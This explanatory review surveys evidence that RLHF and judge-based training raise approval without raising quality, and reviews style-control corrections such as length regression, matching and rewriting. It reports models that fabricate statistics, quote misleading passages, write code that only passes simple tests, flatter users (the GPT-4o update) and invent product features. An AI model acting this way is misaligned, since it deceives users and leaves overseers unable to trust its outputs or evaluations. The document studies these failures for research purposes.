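If people and judges share biases, training could make people approve answers more often without making the answers better. Testing this directly requires people to review answers from before and after training, on questions whose correct answers only the researchers know. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human ratings.) Two of the study's three rewards were learned reward models and the third was a pair of software tests, so the results apply to prompted judges only by analogy.

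### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Groups of people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose one and argued for it. The programming task used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

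For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and another with a general reward model, which imitated votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they observed how their reviewers checked code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 to any other. This reward's correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the correlation between reviewers (0.63) and above that of true correctness with their verdicts (0.49).

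The reviewers had a financial reason to judge carefully. Thirty-five native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, reviewed the reading answers for $3 per correct verdict and $1.50 per wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering reviewed the programs and earned $1 to $9 per verdict, depending on their accuracy and stated confidence. Wen and colleagues had already dropped ten people from each group after a trial round, for reasons such as low accuracy, carelessness and cheating. Reviewers did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

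The readers had the passage but only three minutes, which is far too little time to read 5,000 tokens carefully. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. In both tasks, reviewers stated how confident they were that the answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

The key measure was the share of incorrect answers that reviewers accepted as correct, which the paper calls the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates covered the same questions.

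| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong-answer approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The other two measures require an answer key, so a developer running an ordinary spot check would have seen only the change in approval, which looked like a gain every time. After training with the task-specific reward model, reviewers were wrong more than half the time.

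The wrong-answer approval rates come from roughly 100 questions per task, so each could be about ten points off. The increases of 18 to 24 points are still unlikely to be chance. Error rates rose for most individual reviewers, not just a gullible few: 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, though the last figure is only nine people out of ten. Reviewers also didn't put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

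### How the answers misled reviewers

Wen and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out what had persuaded them. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence became more convincing. Before training, it was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with fabricated statistics about economic benefits, and a reviewer gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

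The trained model also selected real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong option. In a question about a science-fiction story, it quoted several lines to argue that some characters were aliens rather than robots, and a reviewer accepted the lines as the evidence needed. Looking them up would only have confirmed that they were in the text. Before training, the model often contradicted itself, for instance by defending option A at the start of an answer and option B at the end. After training, its arguments for wrong options were more consistent, and their logical errors were harder to spot.

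On programming tasks, incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first. In one example, the reviewer approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, and rejected the earlier model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so reviewers relied even more on their tests. Many reviewers began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of those.

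The reviewers and the reward both used a few simple tests to check programs, and the model learned to write programs that pass simple tests. A spot check can therefore fail because it uses the same method as the reward, even if the reviewers don't favor any style or surface feature.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people review 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and the wrong-answer approval rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards caused most of the effect. But human approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model had learned to choose the right option without learning to explain it, and its weak explanations often left reviewers unsure. In a spot check, reviewers can therefore miss a real gain as well as approve a false one.

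Wen and colleagues write that developers can usually tell that a model has exploited its reward by reading a few examples. But they warn, based on these results, that answers that mislead paid reviewers can also mislead developers, because developers are human too.

### Flaws in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They accept that optimising for human feedback can encourage a model to mislead people, but they dispute the claim that Wen and colleagues used an ordinary training procedure.

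During training, the reading model was given only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward models received no passages. The reading model usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, so the main way left to raise the reward was to sound more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

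They then repaired the run that used the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which handles longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they withheld the missing information again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

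Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real human evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't mention this.

The repaired run weakens the reading results as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the run does not show how people would have judged the repaired model. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing in the 28% of cases it gets wrong. Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, they found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That may have encouraged dense code, but they did not test how much of the result it explains.

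The human results from the original study still matter because the reviewers, unlike the reward model, had the whole passage and were paid to be right, yet they approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the trained models. Developers can also make the study's mistake in practice. If a judge scores answers about a contract without access to the contract, training is likely to favour persuasive answers.

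### Imitating the style of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap between human ratings and ability in models trained without any reward. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's answers, using conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

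When GPT-4 made the same kind of comparison, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. Neither set of ratings rose when Gudibande and colleagues added more imitation data, but both rose when they used larger base models. On benchmarks, however, the models trained on these conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The benchmarks included MMLU for general knowledge, Natural Questions for facts found in Wikipedia and HumanEval for coding.

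Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-structured style without its factual accuracy. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model were asked about two machine-learning algorithms, and both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or plenty of time could easily miss the errors.

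Some of the approval was deserved, because the original models often failed to follow instructions and the imitation models stayed on task. Gudibande and colleagues had also removed coding prompts from the comparison because crowd workers could not review them reliably, so the workers had no chance to notice that coding had not improved. But the factual benchmark could show a real gain, because accuracy on it rose a great deal when the researchers trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the benchmark, Natural Questions.

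This is evidence that people and a judge can both overrate a model even when it wasn't trained to raise its ratings from either. GPT-4 only evaluated these models and never supplied a reward, so they weren't learning to exploit it. The models are old, and today's judges would probably catch many of the factual errors that GPT-4 missed in 2023. It is less clear whether crowd workers would catch more of them now, since they missed them for lack of expertise and time.

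### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

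OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say whether a prompted judge supplied any of the reward, so the case is about rewards based on human approval.

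Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test prompts, which it calls offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some of the internal experts who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

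In this case, the users who approved were receiving the flattery, while the experts who disagreed with them were looking at how the model behaved. This difference may also explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more flattering answer only about half the time. Their raters were comparing answers as outsiders, and people may find flattery more appealing when it is about them.

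OpenAI concluded that it should give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in its decisions, and it promised to block launches over concerns from these tests even when A/B results look good. This is compatible with the warning from Wen and colleagues that spot checks can mislead, because the two cases involve different kinds of failure. Testers can notice a change of tone just by talking to a model, but they can't notice a fabricated statistic that way. OpenAI's testers were also experienced model designers who knew its written rules for how models should behave, so they had a standard other than their own enjoyment.

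A tester who shares the bias that inflated the other measures will tend to like the new model too, so an objection that goes against good scores is unlikely to come from that bias. It deserves attention even when the tester can't name the problem. Approval that matches good scores is much weaker evidence, since a shared bias could produce it too. Giving spot checks more weight is sound if it means taking objections more seriously, but it is risky to let a few satisfied testers settle whether an answer is correct.

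Acting on every objection would also mean rejecting some harmless changes, because people often dislike those too. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble. Without that figure, a single incident described in hindsight can't show how reliable a warning their unease was.

### Training on a judge and then asking people

None of these three cases matches that of a developer who trains a model on a prompted judge's score and then has people read a sample. Few known experiments from 2025 or 2026 take both steps. The closest is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a shop where the chatbot could see each product's features but the customer could not. The customer might need, for example, a television with 8K resolution.

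During the chatbot's training, a language model played the customer, bought something or declined, and chose which of two conversations it preferred. In one version it chose right after the conversation, and in the other it first learned the outcome, such as whether the product met its requirement. In simulations of the first version, the customer's satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of its purchases fell, and the chatbot began claiming features that products didn't have.

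Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the cheapest suitable option scoring 1. The regret rate measures how often buyers chose to return the product.

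| Measure | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained on preferences after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A satisfaction survey taken right after the conversation would have found almost no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that left them worse off on average. People's immediate ratings of the second chatbot did not correlate significantly with the value they got from it.

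The study is only a partial test, for two reasons. Liang and colleagues did not show people the chatbot from before training, so the results show only that people missed a large difference between two trained models, not that they approved a false gain. The shoppers also had no way to check the chatbot's claims. The simulated customer had lacked the same information, so people and the judge shared an ignorance of the facts rather than a taste for some style. Reviewers are still often in this position, because someone who reads an answer about an unfamiliar product or law may know no more than the judge did.

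*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a conflict between satisfaction and honesty. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a shopping benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

Other human checks have supported the judge. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), model judges supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores. The paper's three authors rated 150 responses for harm without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which model or training step each response came from. The evaluation judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), although it rated some types of response as less harmful than they did. People can often recognise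 a harmful response from its text, and these raters used the same written definitions as the judge. These advantages would not help much in catching a plausible factual error. The check also did not cover the judge that supplied the reward.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared a trained model's responses with reference responses. Two of its authors preferred the trained model in 70.0% and 71.5% of 200 comparisons, and GPT-5-nano, a judge not used to train the model, preferred it in 68.5%. Agreement on individual comparisons was weaker, at about 75%, compared with the roughly 57% expected by chance at these win rates. The sample mixed responses from all stages of training, so it can't show whether people and the judge disagreed more near the end, when inflation is likely to be greatest.

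The best recent evidence that training inflates a prompted judge's score comes from a study without human reviewers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times without a reference answer, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The judge also became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, much as the reviewers had in the study by Wen and colleagues.

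Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to criticise solutions as well as write them, and showing the criticism to the judge. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from reference answers, and accuracy stayed high for much longer. But in early trials with no word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems. They attribute this to the judge's bias towards long text. Many people share that bias, so a human reviewer reading the same criticisms might also have rejected correct solutions, but nobody has tested this.

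*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, to check models trained against other judges. Every trained model eventually got close to the highest possible score from the judge that trained it. When that judge did not reason before scoring, the larger judge's scores showed severe exploitation of the reward. When the training judge did reason, the larger judge's scores rose too, with a rapid increase after 700 to 1,000 steps. The models had probably found an effective strategy for earning high rewards, but the two judges' scores cannot show whether that strategy was to write better answers.

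The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because Kenton and colleagues already have reference answers for every problem and a judge whose mistakes increase during training. People could review solutions from several points in the same training run without seeing the reference answers or the judge's votes. How often they approved wrong answers at each point would show whether they start making the same mistakes as the judge.

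## Comparing answers with style held constant

Style control estimates which answer people would prefer if both had the same measured style features, such as length and formatting. Reviewers can apply it after voting, with a regression, or before voting, by pairing answers of similar length or rewriting both answers in the same style.

### Adding style to the regression

In a review that compares a model before and after training, the regression can be as simple as this:

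log-odds that the new answer wins = β + γz

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the new answer wins, so zero means an even chance. The difference in some style feature, such as length, is z, which is positive when the new answer has more of it. The coefficient γ is the change in the log-odds for each unit of z, and β is the preference for the new model when z is zero.

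The reviewer measures the feature in both answers of every pair, calculates z, and fits β and γ to the verdicts. When z is zero, the log-odds are β, so the win rate is 1/(1 + e^−β). Suppose the fit gives β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, and the new answer is typically one unit longer. In a typical pair the log-odds are 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the new answer wins about 65% of the time. At equal length it would win only 52.5%, so most of its lead came with the extra length.

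The estimate of γ depends on variation between pairs. If the new model wins more often on prompts where its answer is much longer than on prompts where it is only slightly longer, γ is positive. The estimate assumes that the two groups of prompts don't otherwise differ in ways that affect the votes, and that a unit of length has the same effect everywhere. The data also need to include some pairs with z near zero. If every new answer is at least twice as long as the old one, the result at equal length is an extrapolation.

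Li and colleagues applied the same idea to the many models on Chatbot Arena. Each model has its own strength β, and four style features enter the equation together:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The features are the number of tokens, markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each one, they divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, then normalised the result so that the coefficients would be comparable. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the original version of their post, gives the coefficients:

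| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features included, a lead of one normalised unit in length raises an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The same lead in lists raises it to less than 51%. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. Any other feature that affects votes but is missing from the regression, such as a confident tone, can distort the coefficients in the same way.

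### How style control changed public rankings

The correction moved some models a long way in August 2024, when LMSYS published these ranks:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

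Claude 3 Opus gained more from the markdown control than from the length control, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. A model's correction depends on the coefficient multiplied by how much its style differs from its opponents' style, so a weak preference can still matter for a model with unusual formatting. The markdown-only control probably also removes some of the effect of length, for the reason given above.

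Arena later added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned each conversation to one of five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the model to insult or make fun of them. In those conversations, controlling for tone would correct for something the user had requested.

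Using a model to label tone also adds measurement error. A regression usually underestimates the effect of a poorly measured feature, so some of the effect of tone probably remains in the corrected scores.

Arena announced that it would extend both controls to every category of its leaderboard. A model's rank can change by a dozen places depending on the controls, so anyone who quotes a rank should say which controls it includes.

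Other leaderboards have adopted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models by the votes of people using its chat application, with controls for length, markdown and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for markdown alone moved o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth. These votes came from ordinary users comparing recent models, so the influence of style on votes has persisted beyond 2024.

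### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction of a judge's verdicts comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The benchmark asks GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to these verdicts:

log-odds that model m beats reference b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh((length_m − length_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)d

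The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh flattens large differences, so that going from 1,000 extra words to 1,100 hardly matters. The last term accounts for the difficulty d of each instruction. The corrected win rate is the predicted chance of winning with the length term set to zero, averaged over all the instructions.

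"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tests a correction for answer length by prompting GPT-4 Turbo to write shorter or longer answers and comparing them with its standard answers. With the standard prompt, its win rate is 50% by definition. Asking it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information lowered the uncorrected win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. With the correction, the win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction therefore removed most of the sensitivity to length, although some of the remaining difference could reflect useful detail.

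Corrected scores can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, sparing those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the short answers' length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction thus raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%. A developer who trains directly on a corrected judge score should expect the model to learn to exploit similar loopholes.

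### Agreement with biased voters

Dubois and colleagues also report that, across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. A larger problem is that Arena voters also prefer longer answers, which affects the Arena ranking itself.

Agreement with people favours a correction that leaves their own bias in place, just as it favours a judge that shares it. An invented example with three models shows how. Q and S again stand for substance and style, people add 0.4 points for each unit of style, and the judge adds 1:

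| Model | Q | S | People (Q + 0.4S) | Judge (Q + S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 1 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| B | 5.8 | 2 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| C | 5.0 | 3 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

The correct order by substance is A, B, C. People rank the models B, A, C, and the judge ranks them C, B, A. The rank correlation between the judge and people is therefore −0.5. Removing all of the judge's bias would produce the correct order and raise the correlation to 0.5. Removing only part of it, so that the judge adds 0.4 points, as people do, would raise the correlation to 1 but put the wrong model, B, first.

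The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is therefore good evidence that AlpacaEval had favoured length more than Arena voters did, and that the correction reduced this difference. It can't show how much bias the judge and the voters still share, and a shared liking for features other than length would help keep the correlation high. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may focus on surface features at the expense of factuality. They also say that AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because people showed similar biases in their data. Models on the leaderboard then gained far more from the judge's bias than they probably would have from people's preferences.

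*WorldPM* (2025) describes how raw votes can hide an improvement in reward models. It tested the models against human preferences with and without a style regression like Arena's, and the gap between the two results widened as the models and their training data grew. It attributes this to larger models favouring style less. If so, an uncorrected comparison with human votes penalises a reward model for being less biased towards style than the voters.

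### Matching answers by length

Matching avoids the assumptions of a regression by comparing only answers of similar length. The reviewer sets a limit in advance, for instance that the longer answer may exceed the shorter by at most 10%, discards pairs that exceed it, and calculates the win rate from the rest. The reviewer should also report how many pairs remain, because the result covers only those pairs.

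If training has doubled the usual length, few pairs of answers will be close enough in length to compare, and those will come from the prompts on which training changed the model least. Sampling several answers from each version and pairing those closest in length keeps more prompts. But it tends to match the old model's unusually long answers with the new model's unusually short ones, and neither may be typical in quality. Dubois and colleagues tested a looser version, which averages the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the reference. It was much easier to game than their regression, because one of the two groups can be very small. Truncating bad answers raised the win rate by about 41 points under this method, compared with 8.5 under the regression.

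Hu and colleagues solved the shortage of pairs by having GPT-4 write five reference answers for each AlpacaEval question, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. They compared each tested answer with the reference in its own band. They then used these comparisons to examine whether a gain from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had come from length. The training had made the answers of three TÜLU 2 models about 80 words longer.

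| Model size | Gain in win rate, ordinary references | Gain in win rate, matched references |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +4.7 points | +3.2 points |
| 13 billion parameters | +6.5 points | +5.1 points |
| 70 billion parameters | +8.3 points | +7.0 points |

Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain remained after matching. The comparison is approximate because the matched references were also easier to beat, and GPT-4 gave all the verdicts. A style feature other than length could have produced part of the remaining gain.

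Matching length can also hide a real fault. One question asked whether a tweet was offensive, and the tested model wrote several hundred words about it. A person preferred the much shorter original reference, while GPT-4 preferred the long answer. When the reference was of similar length, the person and GPT-4 agreed. Hu and colleagues present this as a success for matching, but the model's answer was still far too long for the question. Its length no longer counted against it because the new reference was just as long.

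### Rewriting both answers into one style

Rewriting changes the answers reviewers see instead of adjusting their votes. A language model that isn't told which model wrote which answer rewrites both in the same plain style, and reviewers compare the results. Its instructions have to forbid adding, dropping or correcting claims, because correcting mistakes will make the worse answer look as good as the better one. One advantage over matching is that an answer with more content can stay longer.

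*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) provides a strict version of this procedure for questions with short answers. A model puts two given answers into responses that have the same style and differ only in the part that answers the question. It then checks whether the surrounding text reveals the answer. This works when the answer is a name or a date. In a longer explanation, the reasoning is part of what reviewers should judge, so it can't be made identical in both responses.

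Someone then has to check that the content survived. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) had annotators score each rewrite on a five-point scale for whether it kept all the important information, invented nothing and did not mix up or misrepresent facts. For long answers, *PSST* (2023) recommends checking whether the rewrite answers the same questions as the original. Any question that only the original answers points to missing information. In the paper's tests, this method agreed well with people's ratings of how much meaning had survived. A reviewer should check both models' rewrites and report how many failed for each, since discarding more answers from one model could bias the result.

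Expressed confidence is the hardest feature to rewrite because changing the tone can also change the claim, as when "the treatment probably works" becomes "the treatment works". If the rewriter removes every hedge, a properly cautious answer becomes wrong. A safer rule is to keep each hedge attached to its claim and remove only general assurances, such as an opening promise of a definitive answer.

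The published tests of rewriting use model judges, so its effect on human reviewers remains unknown. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined judges' tendency to favour their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in an "attractive" style and again in a humorous one. Measured self-preference for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4% to 7.2% with the attractive style and 5.9% with the humorous one. For the 72B version, it fell from 2.0% to 1.4% and 1.2%. Rewriting therefore removed part of the bias, and the rest may have come from the content.

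*RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions to maths problems that a judge had misgraded by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format while preserving their logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points. Some of the improvement in the other 11.1% may be due to chance, because some cases chosen for large errors will usually show smaller ones when graded again. The judge mainly had trouble with the students' reasoning, which a cleaner presentation could not fix. Rewriting has the same limit for human reviewers. The fabricated statistics that misled reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues would remain in a faithful rewrite, and reviewers could expose them only by checking a source.

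### The dispute over over-correction

Critics of style control argue that it discards real quality. Some of the extra length may be useful information, and clear writing is part of what makes an answer good, because readers get more from a clear explanation than from an equally correct one that is hard to follow. A regression can't separate these benefits from padding, because it attributes to length everything that varies with it. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that people want to compare answers as if they were equally long.

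Hu and colleagues provide evidence for this criticism. They gave GPT-4 different instructions and had people and the judge compare its answers with the references. The table shows win rates in per cent:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary references | People, matched references | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
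| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 58.9 | 49.4 |

The middle column is a better test of the length-controlled win rate than the first, because the people in the first column saw answers of unequal length and their votes include the length preference that the correction is meant to remove. The last column differs from the middle one by about 6, 2 and 10 points. Hu and colleagues compare it with the first column instead, find differences of up to 24 points, and conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable. The last row still supports their criticism. People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 59% of the time even against references of similar length, while the length-controlled judge rated them no better than the standard answers.

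Loading time on Scale AI's leaderboard raises the same problem. People tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects they associated the wait with more careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. But thinking causes longer waits, and thinking versions did win more often on difficult prompts, so the control may have removed some of the benefit of thinking along with the effect of the wait.

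Defenders of style control can reply that leaving scores uncorrected is worse when a model is trained on a judge score. One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval win rate across a 41-point range without changing what the model knew, and training can raise the score in the same way. Votes also leave out much of the burden of reading a long answer, since paid reviewers have less reason to resent the time than users in a hurry. An uncorrected win rate gives credit for extra length whether or not it adds useful information, and if it does, a developer should be able to point to that information.

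Much of this dispute comes from asking two different questions. The uncorrected win rate is the right measure of whether readers like the new answers, and the critics are right that the corrected rate understates this. Neither rate alone shows whether substance improved, but together they can give a range. Suppose longer answers win partly because they contain more information and partly because people like length, and no other style feature has changed. The uncorrected rate then includes both effects and the corrected rate includes neither, so in the earlier example the win rate due to substance would lie between 52.5% and 65%.

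An experiment could narrow the range. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials that vary length and markdown directly, instead of relying on the differences that models happen to produce. Adding words without adding claims would isolate the effect of padding. But the range holds only if no other style feature has changed, and training can easily change others.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

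Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what can happen when developers correct a reward for only one feature. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They trained four models at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8), with different random seeds and 600 steps per run. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers in the model's own words. The models also output an estimate of how likely each TriviaQA answer was to be correct.

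| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, without lowering MMLU accuracy. On TriviaQA, however, the model with the strongest penalty was right much less often, while its stated confidence was slightly higher and became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty was responsible.

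Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias redirects training towards another feature that increases the reward. They suggest that reward models tend to score confident answers highly, so when length is penalised, dropping hedges raises the score both by making the answer sound more confident and by shortening it. They did not test whether this reward model gives confident answers higher scores, so the mechanism is plausible but unproven.

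The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mainly because accuracy fell. The model being wrong more often accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher stated confidence for the other 4. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It shows that substitution can happen under ordinary training, but not how often it does or whether a prompted judge would cause it.

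Other features could also take the place of length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers considered at fault. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although the models they trained showed no clear change in how often they gave in to a user's objections. They also cite earlier experiments in which a model trained with a length penalty drifted towards overcautious refusals.

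Reviewers who control only for length could easily approve the model trained with λ = 8. Its answers are shorter, so nobody would suspect padding, and a regression on length would adjust the comparison in its favour. But reviewers would still be comparing confident answers with more cautious ones, and Hosking and colleagues found that their crowdworkers missed far more factual errors when the tone was authoritative. Controlling for length doesn't correct that bias and may make reviewers less likely to look for it.

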